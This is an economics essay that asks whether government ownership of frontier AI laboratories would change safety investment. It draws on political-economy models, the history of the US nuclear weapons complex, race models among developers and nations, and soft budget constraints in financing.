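Most of the models so far assume that a government owner wants what is best for the public. Shleifer and Vishny, Hart's co-authors on the 1997 paper, had already dropped that assumption in *Politicians and Firms* (1994), which starts from state firms that hire too many people, build plants in politically loyal regions and make what politicians want. French politicians, for example, chose to build the supersonic Concorde instead of an airliner with a wider market. The state firms of Russia, Romania and East Germany were among the worst polluters, although economists often justify public ownership as a cure for harms such as pollution.

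### Bargaining over a political project

Their model has a politician, a manager who also represents the firm's shareholders, and a Treasury that pays whatever the politician can get out of it. The politician wants the firm to do something that earns it no money. In the paper this is employing unneeded workers, but for an AI developer it could be building a showcase model that no customer would pay for. She can offer the firm a subsidy, which loses her some political support, though usually less than a dollar's worth for each dollar of subsidy, because the money isn't hers.

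Suppose that a project costing *S* million dollars is worth 10√S million to her, and that a subsidy of *T* million costs her T²/200 million in lost support. Without the project, the firm would make a $50 million profit. The table gives the results in millions of dollars if nobody pays bribes.

| Type of firm | Who decides on the project | Who receives the profit | Spent on the project | Net cost to the Treasury |
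|---|---|---|---|---|
| State firm | Politician | Treasury | 63 | 63 |
| Tightly regulated private firm | Politician | Shareholders | 100 | 50 |
| State firm with an independent manager | Manager | Treasury | 40 | 79 |
| Private firm that can accept a subsidy | Manager | Shareholders | 40 | 79 |
| Private firm too profitable to subsidise without a scandal | Manager | Shareholders | 0 | 0 |

In the state firm, the politician expands the project until spending another dollar on it gains her no more support than she loses from the larger subsidy. The project is largest in the regulated firm because she spends its $50 million profit before asking the Treasury for anything. The project is smaller under an independent manager, but she has to buy his agreement, so the Treasury pays $79 million for a $40 million project.

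With unlimited bribery, the first four firms would all spend $25 million on the project and cost the Treasury $100 million. The politician and the manager would choose whatever gave them the most in total and then divide the gains with cash payments, so ownership would make no difference. Shleifer and Vishny consider limited bribery more realistic, partly because a politician who has taken a bribe can demand another and no court will stop her.

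Shleifer and Vishny say in a footnote that the politician may want something good for society, such as low pollution, so the project doesn't have to be wasteful. If she wanted safety research as much as she wanted the showcase model, the state laboratory would spend $63 million on it, the independent firms $40 million, and the very profitable firm only what its customers reward. Political control therefore raises safety investment if the politician wants safety, and otherwise may divert money and staff from it.

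Shleifer and Vishny assume what politicians want instead of deriving it from how elections work. They accept that a model of a well-meaning but badly informed politician may suit research projects better than their own. A frontier laboratory is a research project, so the politician who controls it might neglect a danger because nobody told her about it.

### Corruption and patronage

The 1997 paper examines how a self-interested politician would choose between public and private provision. In its corruption case, she decides whether to privatise, and an honest official later negotiates the contract. Suppose the basic service is worth $20 million more than it costs. With the gains from the earlier worked example, the total is $27.5 million under private ownership and $29.4 million under public ownership with an irreplaceable manager.

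A private owner expects half of the total, so rival buyers would pay the politician bribes of up to about $13.8 million for the facility. Nobody would pay the politician to become its public manager, because the official could replace the manager before he learned anything that made him valuable. The politician therefore privatises the facility, and the public loses $1.9 million.

Patronage has the opposite effect. A politician who wants to reward supporters with jobs or high wages can usually do so more easily in a public agency, so she keeps too much in-house. Hart and colleagues suggest that overstaffing may have led Air France and Lufthansa to offer better service than was worth paying for. A state laboratory with too many safety inspectors would similarly waste money but might be safer.

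Neither case fits frontier AI closely. The American developers are already private, so corruption would more likely affect the terms of their government contracts, or a decision to leave them alone, than a sale. A few thousand researchers are also not many voters, so a politician would probably want a laboratory for what its models can do.

### What a government would want from frontier AI

A government might want its own laboratory even if it were no safer than a private one. Hart and colleagues argue against contracting out foreign policy because the government changes its mind so often that it would have to keep paying the contractor to do something different. Military and intelligence uses of AI may change just as quickly.

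The table below lists six aims a government might have. The effects shown are judgements, and a real government would have several of these aims at once.

| Aim | Why it might raise safety investment | Why it might lower it | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Commanders need systems that obey, and enemies must not steal them | Delay gives away a lead | More security, less testing time |
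| Intelligence | Agencies protect their secrets well | Outside testers can't see the models | More security, less outside review |
| Economic lead | Businesses want reliable models | A delay holds back exports and growth | Much like a private company |
| Prestige | A public failure is embarrassing | Being first gets the attention | Lower, especially before a launch |
| Control over information | Staff learn to control what a model says | Effort goes into blocking criticism of the government | Lower, though spending on "safeguards" may rise |
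| Avoiding a public disaster | Voters punish visible accidents | Officials can hide some harms instead | Higher for harms that voters would notice |

A state-owned laboratory in the United States would probably put military advantage first. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects that a government project would aim to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which matches or exceeds people at every mental task) before America's adversaries do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build it first. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to be willing to slow down if they can't make the technology safe. She also cites a RAND Corporation report which found that companies may be unable to protect their models from determined foreign states without government help, so a laboratory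 with a national security mission could improve at least that part of safety.

Fear of a disaster does give ministers a reason to fund safety work, but secrecy weakens it. Suppose that $5 million of safety work would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point, so it is worth $10 million to the public. A minister who approves the work loses political support that she values at $2 million, and she would lose support that she values at $300 million if voters learned of an accident. At an open laboratory, where voters would learn of any accident, the work saves her $3 million on average, so she approves it. If secrecy means that voters would learn of only 30 per cent of such accidents, it saves her $0.9 million on average, so she refuses.

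### The nuclear weapons complex

The American nuclear weapons complex is an example of state ownership with a security mission. For several decades, the government owned the plants and decided what they made, while companies and universities ran them under contract.

*Closing the Circle* (Gosling and Fehner, 1994), a draft history by Energy Department historians, traces the department's origins to the wartime Manhattan Project. The project's one purpose was to build a usable bomb. Secrecy kept local people and health departments from reviewing its plants, so the project set its own limits on radiation exposure. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, allowed people to know only what they needed for their jobs, which made it harder for the sites to learn from one another about new hazards.

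The Manhattan Project invested in some kinds of safety. Its radiation specialists acted almost as if any exposure could do harm, and they screened workers for early signs of damage. Stafford Warren, who headed its medical section, thought better practices saved more resources than they used, because contamination deprived the project of scarce workers and materials. But many contractors still worked in conditions that the project's leading laboratory would not have allowed.

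Radioactive waste got less attention because it seemed unlikely to hurt anyone soon. At Hanford, a plutonium production site in Washington state, the chemical company Du Pont stored highly radioactive liquid in underground tanks as a stopgap. Its contract left the waste with the government, so Du Pont apparently had no long-term liability for it. Officials expected to find a permanent solution after the war. A civilian agency took over in 1947, but the law still put defence first, and the government built new plants during the Cold War before anyone had solved the waste problem.

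By early 1989, safety problems had shut the three main weapons production facilities, and cleaning up the complex would cost an estimated $81 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The Rocky Flats plutonium plant in Colorado had closed a building after an accident exposed three people to radioactive material. Time's *Bad Scene at Rocky Flats* reports that Energy Secretary John Herrington assured President Reagan that his department could still make nuclear bombs. Herrington also planned to restart a reactor at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, possibly within months.

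His successor, James Watkins, admitted that the complex had been secretive and so focused on making weapons that it had little concern for the environment. In June 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘New Course’ in Nuclear Safety Disclosed*, he called the department's system for protecting health and the environment a failure. He announced inspection teams, faster clean-up, and contracts that put more emphasis on rewarding compliance with the law, which suggests that the old contracts had mostly rewarded other things. That month, FBI agents searched Rocky Flats for evidence of environmental crimes, and Rockwell, the company that ran it, later pleaded guilty to several.

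A private polluter would have faced lawsuits much earlier. Alvarez and Makhijani, two critics of the complex, wrote that the Reagan administration's policies prevented the Environmental Protection Agency and the states from suing the department. The government was the polluter and also decided whether to enforce the law against itself.

The private contractors may deserve some of the blame, since they could save money by cutting corners, like the prison operators in the 1997 model. A private arms maker with the same secrecy and deadlines might have done as badly. Still, the government chose the goals, and safety spending followed them fairly closely. The project protected workers it couldn't easily replace, while people living near the waste had to wait for protection.

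A state AI laboratory with a security mission might follow the same pattern. It would have good reason to fund monitoring of its agents and protection of its models against theft, since failures there would damage its own work. It would have less reason to fund research into harms that appear slowly or affect people outside the programme. A state owner can still put safety ahead of its mission, as the department did when it halted production of tritium, which warheads need and which decays within years. By then, however, the government had been making weapons for more than forty years.

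### Can a charter bind the owner?

A supporter of public ownership can reply that the weapons complex had bad rules and that a new laboratory could start with better ones. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features for a government AGI project, without taking a position on whether the government should start one.

| Feature | What it would do | How a government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Staff report dangerous capabilities quickly, and can challenge decisions without reprisals | The president could cancel the reporting rules, but only Congress could repeal protections written into law |
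| Emergency pauses | Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run, and longer pauses need more senior approval | The project's leaders could rewrite the rule unless it is in a statute |
| Board | Technical experts approve larger training runs and uses of new models in research | Congress could repeal its powers, and the president could leave seats empty |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work, and another estimates the risk | The president could dismiss an inspector general, and the project could close the other team |
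| Intelligence and planning | An office separate from the builders tracks rivals and prepares for crises | The defence secretary could close it |
| Verification | A national laboratory develops ways to check that countries obey an AI treaty | Congress could stop funding it, but published methods would remain |
| Limits on automated research | The board approves how much AI systems may do to speed up AI research | The board itself could relax them |

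Governments have already undone similar arrangements. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump reversed it in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the planning office to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which the defence secretary ordered closed in March 2025.

The board would be harder to remove because an act of Congress would establish it. It would also be stronger than the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created to oversee the weapons plants. The Energy Department must respond to that board's recommendations but can refuse them, whereas the AGI board could forbid a training run. At each checkpoint, a supermajority of the board would have to accept the technical team's safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.

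The nuclear board has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. If the AGI board copied that and required two-thirds of the votes, a full board would need four votes to approve anything, including at least one from outside the largest party. But if the president left two seats empty, three members of a single party could approve anything. Requiring four votes regardless of vacancies would prevent this, although empty seats could then stop the project.

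According to Hastings-Woodhouse, a single national project has one advantage over rival companies, which is that it can set one threshold for pausing without the risk that a less careful domestic competitor will overtake it. She thinks pauses are likely, because it may be impossible to write a convincing safety case for a much more advanced model before training it. A government that adopted her rules would therefore agree in advance to delay the technology it founded the laboratory to develop.

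Shleifer and Vishny's model suggests that politicians would resent an independent board at a state-owned laboratory. They argue that the more independent a state firm is, the less politicians gain from owning it and the more likely they are to sell it. In France, the strong civil service limited how far a new government could change state firms, and conservative governments privatised them. Politicians who couldn't direct an AI laboratory might sell it too, or start a second one without a board.

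A charter can still help if undoing it is slow and public. Repealing a statute takes votes in Congress, which gives staff and voters time to object. The board might last longer if politicians also found it useful, for example because they could blame it for a delay.

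## Which losses a company and a nation take into account

Even a board that politicians cannot weaken has to decide how much delay a danger justifies, and its decision depends on whose losses its members count. Economists say an owner internalises a harm when it bears the harm itself or treats other people's losses as its own. The more of the harm an owner internalises, the more it will spend on safety.

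### Shares of a disaster

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI disasters would cost the world 100 units on average if nobody spent anything on safety, and that spending *s* units on safety cuts this expected loss to 100/(1 + *s*). An owner that bears a share φ (phi) of the loss will choose *s* to minimise its total cost, 100φ/(1 + *s*) + *s*. It stops spending when one more unit would cut its share of the expected loss by exactly one unit, which gives *s* = √(100φ) − 1.

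| Who decides | Share of the loss it bears | Safety spending | Expected loss that remains | Total cost to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everybody | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| A nation | 0.25 | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| A company | 0.04 | 1 | 50 | 51 |

The company's share is small partly because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares. If Anthropic, at its valuation of $1.3 trillion, caused $32.5 trillion of damage, it would run out of money after paying for 4 per cent of it, and its shareholders would lose nothing from the rest. If the disaster in the example were ten times worse, the company would still spend 1 unit, because it would go bankrupt either way. The nation would raise its spending to about 15, and someone who counted everybody's losses would spend about 31.

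Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, concludes that a race to build AI stops only if developers take the cost of ruin into account, and works out how much liability that would require. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, however high the law sets its liability.

Some owners care about losses beyond the value of their shares in the developer. A founder would want to avoid a disaster caused by his company that could kill him. An index fund owns part of thousands of other companies that a disaster would damage, so it has a financial reason to want more safety than a founder whose wealth is all in one developer. But founders hold most of the votes at several leading developers.

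A nation's share of a global loss depends on whether it counts output or lives. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output but has about 4 per cent of its people. A government that cared only about American lives would therefore take into account about 4 per cent of the losses from a disaster that struck everyone equally, the same share as the company in the example.

The nation would have far more to lose than the company. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. A company worth $1.3 trillion has an expected loss of only $13 billion from a 1 per cent risk of being wiped out.

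Jones points out that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, which is about $300 billion in the United States. This calculation gives no weight to future generations.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arrives at a much higher figure. It finds that people should be willing to pay at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove the risk completely, even if they put it as low as the AI researcher Yann LeCun does. Jones allows for the possibility that the money removes only part of the risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* also puts actual spending on AI safety at close to zero per cent of the world's GDP. Governments could have paid for safety research without owning a laboratory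 and mostly haven't, so a takeover would not necessarily make them act on what they stand to lose.

Most such decisions give even less weight to future people than to foreigners. At the 3 per cent annual discount rate used in *The Economics of p(doom)*, a loss a century from now counts for about 5 per cent of the same loss today. A politician who faces an election in two years may discount future losses more heavily.

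Nations can also leave safety work to each other. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, argue that companies and countries may underinvest because they benefit from others' safety work without paying for it. Suppose that two nations each bear a quarter of the loss and can use each other's published research. Each wants a total of 4 units, so together they spend 4, less than half of what the world needs. A company that can also use this research will spend nothing, because 4 units is more than it wanted.

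Blomquist and colleagues add that a great power may gain enough from safety to pay for it alone, as the nation in the example does. But they warn that great powers acting separately may also race one another.

### When delay costs a nation more than a company

Safety work often takes time, and a nation may fear losing its lead over a rival. If each unit of safety spending also reduces the nation's strategic advantage by *v* units, the nation chooses s = 5/√(1 + v) − 1. When *v* is 3, it spends 1.5 units instead of 4. Once *v* exceeds 5.25, it spends less than the company, and when *v* reaches 24, it spends nothing.

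This assumes that delay costs the company nothing, which overstates how much it would spend on safety. If each unit of safety also costs the company 1 unit in lost sales, its safety spending falls to about 0.4, and *v* has to exceed 11.5 before the nation spends less than the company. So a state-owned laboratory is less safe than a private one only if its government cares much more about losing time than the company does.

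Nobody has measured *v*, but some people think it is very high. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, claims that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, countries are especially likely to face this trade-off if they believe that others aren't adopting comparable safety measures. *v* therefore depends partly on what a government believes about its rivals.

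For the world as a whole, *v* is mostly not a loss, because one country's lost lead is another country's gain. When companies compete for customers, one company's loss is likewise mostly another's gain.

### Why companies race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study whether two companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading company gets ahead of it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits, the only loss they take into account.

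Suppose that both companies' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced, and that safety knowledge advances at half their top speed. Slowing to the pace of safety knowledge would halve that growth, but both companies would still be better off slowing down if racing brings a risk of disaster of more than 5 per cent a year. They may race even then, because each might race if it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing stops being stable only at an even higher risk.

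Companies in this model are more likely to hold back if they count some of the public's losses or give more weight to future profits. A government could do both to a greater extent than a company. But holding back is harder if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can then build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, in which case a secret state laboratory would make it harder for the two countries to slow down together.

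In that model, companies can't speed up safety research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), they divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives.

They also find that a company expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of companies is below a critical value. Above that value, a company expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off but races anyway. Suppose, to illustrate with invented numbers, that AGI would earn the winner $500 billion and that a disaster would cost each company $1 trillion, whoever caused it.

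| Risk of disaster | Average result for the winner | Average result for a company that doesn't win |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (few companies) | +$200 billion | −$200 billion |
| 40% (many companies) | −$100 billion | −$400 billion |

In the second row, every company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody will build it, each company is $300 billion better off as the winner. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit companies whether or not they were in the market, so they might as well try to win.

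Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI safer depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size, and Dziuda and her co-authors expect extra resources to improve safety mainly when there are few companies. A government that invests new money in a developer, as the US government did with Intel, might therefore make AI safer in a small market and more dangerous in a large one.

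### One cautious laboratory or one rule for all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much racing speeds companies up. The model follows three laboratories from an AI that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field. The laboratories devote a fixed 5 per cent of their computing power to safety research.

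Gan estimates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger for a laboratory to accept it. If all three laboratories had to move at the same pace, they would accept a delay that reduced the danger by 0.25 per cent, just enough to make up for getting their money a month later. A laboratory racing the others would require a reduction of 8.3 per cent. Most of the difference, 7.5 points, comes from the fear that a rival will win the market. Another 0.5 points come from each laboratory bearing only part of the danger that its own speed adds.

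| | Computing power used for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One slows to the common pace, the others respond | 0.06% at one, 35% at the others | 57% |
| All three race, but spend 25% on safety research | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 6% |

The third row is evidence against relying on safety spending alone. When each laboratory devotes five times as much of its computing power to safety, it also races faster, which offsets part of the benefit. A laboratory that slows down on its own achieves only 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would.

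These numbers come from a scenario, not from data. Gan takes the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk from racing is 25 per cent instead, a common rule reduces it to about 4 per cent. The model leaves out foreign laboratories and any revenue from customers during the race. The strictest rule almost stops capability research and lengthens an 18-month race to 69 months, which no government is likely to allow.

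The common rule in this model maximises the laboratories' own returns and ignores harm to the public. Gan's formula gives the same slow pace for a single laboratory, even a private one, because that laboratory has no rival. A state monopoly could be even more careful if it counted the public's losses, or less careful if it treated a foreign laboratory as its rival.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a government could also help, at least in some circumstances, by entering the race with a cautious laboratory of its own. If that laboratory won, the first AGI would be safer. It might also slow private companies, which in the model respond to a credible commitment to go slowly by slowing down themselves. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, Switzerland is already pursuing something similar.

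Gan's results suggest that rivals may not respond this way. With three laboratories, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With four laboratories, the threshold rises from three times to eight.

The outcome also depends on whether the government adds a laboratory or takes over an existing one. Taking over one of the three and slowing it down corresponds to the second row of the table. Adding a fourth that behaved like the others would lead every laboratory to devote 95 per cent of its computing power to capability research. Gan doesn't model a newcomer that is cautious from the start. Such a laboratory would need to be good enough to win, or its rivals would have no reason to pay attention to it, and it would have to stay cautious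 when politicians wanted results.

### The industry's calls for a common pace

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

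Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. Bueno de Mesquita similarly suggested that companies may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because each company loses less by being careful when a rule binds them all. Their self-interest doesn't make the rule a bad idea, and the same rule could both slow a dangerous race and keep out new competitors.

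The companies' voluntary commitments don't yet include a common pace. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to set up internal controls, a team to check them, outside audits and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, so Gan expects it won't slow the race, although the audits could make it less dangerous.

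Gan also argues that a voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't last, since each company would gain by breaking it. The model suggests that Anthropic's six-week delay in November will achieve little unless other companies do the same. Competitors who agree on a pace may also face antitrust problems.

### Would one national project end the race?

A single national project would end the race between American companies. Its supporters also think it would help the United States beat China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", as quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. If he is right, the United States can't avoid an international race, and a single project could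 at least compete with better security and without domestic rivals cutting corners.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the military assumption and draw the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would let one country overpower the others, its rivals have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. A technology that powerful would also threaten its owner if it got out of control. If the owner kept control, whoever ran the project could gain too much power for democracy to survive.

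The disagreement is partly about what kind of game the countries are playing. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** hold back | 3 | 0 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** race | 4 | 1 |
| **Trust dilemma:** hold back | 4 | 0 |
| **Trust dilemma:** race | 3 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it would race even if it were certain that its rival was holding back. Katzke and Futerman think the trust dilemma is the right description. In a trust dilemma, winning the race is worse than nobody racing, so a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that its rival will too. Inspections could persuade it of this.

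RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but the model predicts that they will sabotage each other. The prospect of AI "wonder weapons" and pre-emptive strikes worsens the dilemma.

The most important question is whether winning the race to superintelligence is better than a mutual halt. It isn't if superintelligence is as hard to control as Katzke and Futerman fear. But governments act on their beliefs, and officials who expect to control it will think they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

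In a trust dilemma, announcing a national project could be a serious mistake. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, a crash programme in the United States might persuade China to start one. Private companies can also alarm a foreign government, but it would find a programme that the president launched to win the race harder to dismiss.

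Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That may be too optimistic, because the leading models are already commercial products that run on the same kinds of chips. If a state project were kept separate from commercial AI, its few government sites might be easier to inspect than several companies' data centres, but they would also be easier to attack.

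In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a compromise in which the United States, its allies and private companies would form a partnership to train the most advanced models at highly secure sites. Access to advanced chips would give countries a reason to join. Belfield expects the partnership to be safer and less threatening than a project run by a single country or by big technology companies.

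In the earlier example, partners who together bore half of the world's loss would spend about 6 units on safety, while the nation alone would spend 4. If they lost 5.25 units of advantage to delay for each unit of safety, they would still spend only 1.8. Adding allies therefore helps, but less than an agreement with the main rival would. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries in the last of five phases and thinks building institutions like this may take years or decades, so the rivalry with China could continue for most of that time.

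## Investors who can refuse money and governments that keep paying

These laboratories, whether private, national or shared between allies, all need continued funding for larger models. A private developer has to persuade investors, who can refuse, while a state-owned laboratory depends on its government, and governments often keep paying for projects they wouldn't choose to start again.

### Kornai's factories

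The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied this habit in the 1970s. Hungary's unprofitable state firms kept operating because the state covered their losses. An organisation has a hard budget constraint if it bears its own losses and can go bankrupt, and a soft one if it expects someone else to cover its losses. That expectation affects which projects it is willing to start.

*Kornai goes to Kenya* (Leeson, Harris and Myers, 2020) explains that a government can soften a budget with subsidies, with cheap loans or guarantees, or with policies that commit it to further support. The managers Kornai described wanted to expand and had little reason to worry about the cost. They ordered more inputs than the economy could supply, which caused constant shortages. Managers of an AI laboratory in the same position would over-order computing power.

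The problem also occurs outside socialist countries. Leeson and colleagues studied a land reform in Kenya that foreign donors largely paid for. One of the agencies in charge lost money for ten consecutive years, and another never coordinated the others, as it was meant to, but both kept operating. Somebody eventually has to cover such losses. In the last years of the Soviet Union, the government's deficit rose from zero to 30 per cent of GDP, which Guriev (2017), in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, blames mainly on soft budgets in defence, energy and agriculture.

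### Why a lender pays twice

Most early explanations of soft budgets were political, such as a government's fear of unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a lender who cares only about money can also keep funding failing projects.

Suppose a manager asks a bank for $10 million. A good project finishes within a year and repays the loan with a profit. A bad project has earned nothing by then and needs another $10 million, after which the bank can recover $12 million. The manager knows which kind she has, but the bank finds out only after it has lent the first $10 million.

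A bad project loses $8 million overall, so the bank would have turned it down if it had known this. But once the bank has lent the first $10 million, lending another $10 million brings back $12 million, while stopping brings back nothing. The bank therefore pays, which cuts its loss from $10 million to $8 million. Managers foresee this, so they wouldn't believe a threat to refuse the second payment. Those with bad projects apply for loans too, because they gain experience and reputation from a finished project and lose by being stopped halfway.

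Now suppose the first bank has only $10 million, so the manager needs a second bank to finish. A finished bad project sells for $20 million if it succeeds and for nothing if it fails. Its chance of success is 70 per cent if the first bank spends $2 million supervising it closely, and 40 per cent if it doesn't.

A single bank would supervise closely, since doing so raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, which is worth $6 million to it. With two banks, the second can't see how well the first supervises. Even if it trusted the first bank to supervise closely, it would want about $14.3 million of the $20 million in return for its loan. That leaves the first bank $5.7 million if the project succeeds. Close supervision would then gain it only $1.7 million, less than the cost, so it doesn't supervise closely.

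| | One bank with $20 million | Two banks with $10 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a finished bad project succeeds | 70% | 40% |
| Amount recovered, after the cost of supervision | $12 million | $8 million |
| Does anyone make the second payment? | Yes | No |
| Does a manager with a bad project apply? | Yes | No |

Because two banks work together less well than one, the second bank won't pay $10 million to recover $8 million. Its refusal is believable, so bad projects never begin, which is a better result than a single bank would achieve here.

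A government that wants the best for everyone is worse at refusing money than a profit-seeking bank, because it also counts what the manager and her staff gain from finishing a project. If that gain is worth $3 million, the government will pay $10 million to finish a project that recovers only $8 million. It also has more money to lend than any other lender, because it can print it.

### Officials with a failure to hide

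The government in that example at least knows what it is paying for. In Guriev's model, an official supervises a state firm for a politician who knows much less about the firm. The politician wants the firm to do well and promises the official a bonus if it does.

Suppose the bonus is $100,000 and the firm's first project fails. Closing the firm would reveal the failure and cost the official his bonus. If he gives the firm another $50 million instead, the firm has a 20 per cent chance of earning $100 million. The public loses $30 million on average, but the official expects to gain $20,000. The politician may know that officials do this and still find the bonus worth offering, because it makes them choose projects more carefully at the start.

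Firms that expect a rescue can also outbid private firms for capital and workers. The surviving state firms may then be larger and more profitable than private ones, even though they are worse run on average. A state-owned laboratory could look successful for the same reason, and that would be an argument for giving it more money.

Private lenders sometimes hide failures too. Guriev cites research on Japanese banks that kept renewing loans to inefficient firms to avoid admitting losses to the regulator. But those banks could probably count on a rescue of their own, so they weren't spending only their shareholders' money.

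Soft budgets also help explain why public managers have weak incentives. Hart and colleagues assumed that a public manager is easier to replace than a private owner. Eggleston (2008), in *Soft budget constraints and the property rights theory of ownership*, drops that assumption. She argues that governments have rational grounds to give their own providers softer budgets, and that this leaves the managers without control rights, so their incentives are weak.

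If the government covers a laboratory's deficit, a manager who saves $1 million mainly reduces the next grant by $1 million. The government pays for the manager's decisions, so it has good reason to insist on approving them, as it does in the 1997 model. If Eggleston is right, hiring irreplaceable researchers wouldn't be enough to give a state-owned laboratory strong incentives. Its managers would also have to believe that the government might refuse to pay.

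### Can investors slow a private developer?

Financing frontier AI resembles the bank's problem. A developer often needs money for its next generation of models before the current one has paid for itself, which gives investors repeated chances to refuse.

In September 2026, OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By 1 December it was seeking no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors had shown less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had not yet completed the deal.

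The lower price alone would hardly have slowed OpenAI, since $30 billion buys 2.1 per cent of a company worth $1.4 trillion and 2.4 per cent of one worth $1.25 trillion. The missing $10 billion matters more, but it would cover only about three weeks of OpenAI's computing commitments. Altman said in November 2025 that these came to $1.4 trillion over eight years, or $175 billion a year if spread evenly.

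It's less clear whether investors delayed OpenAI's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Dina (2026) reported on 29 June, in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, that the company was considering waiting while Altman held out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public", and Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that market conditions weren't the reason. The attack on Hugging Face, which other coverage links to the postponement, can't be the whole explanation because it happened about two weeks after Dina's report. OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

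Anthropic had no trouble finding buyers, even though the Nasdaq index had fallen by more than 11 per cent since early October, partly because investors feared an AI bubble. It offered its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day, 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At the offer price the company was worth about $1.5 trillion.

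The share sale raised $81.3 billion, of which about $1.9 billion went to Anthropic's founders, who sold some of their shares. With another $26 billion planned from private investors, the company stood to receive about $105 billion.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, and its "adjusted operating income" was $1.6 billion, compared with a loss of $1.8 billion a year earlier. These figures imply costs of about $14.7 billion in six months. At that rate, the new money would cover Anthropic's costs for three and a half years even if it earned nothing. The money will run out sooner if each model costs several times as much as the last, but for now investors can't stop Anthropic by refusing to give it more.

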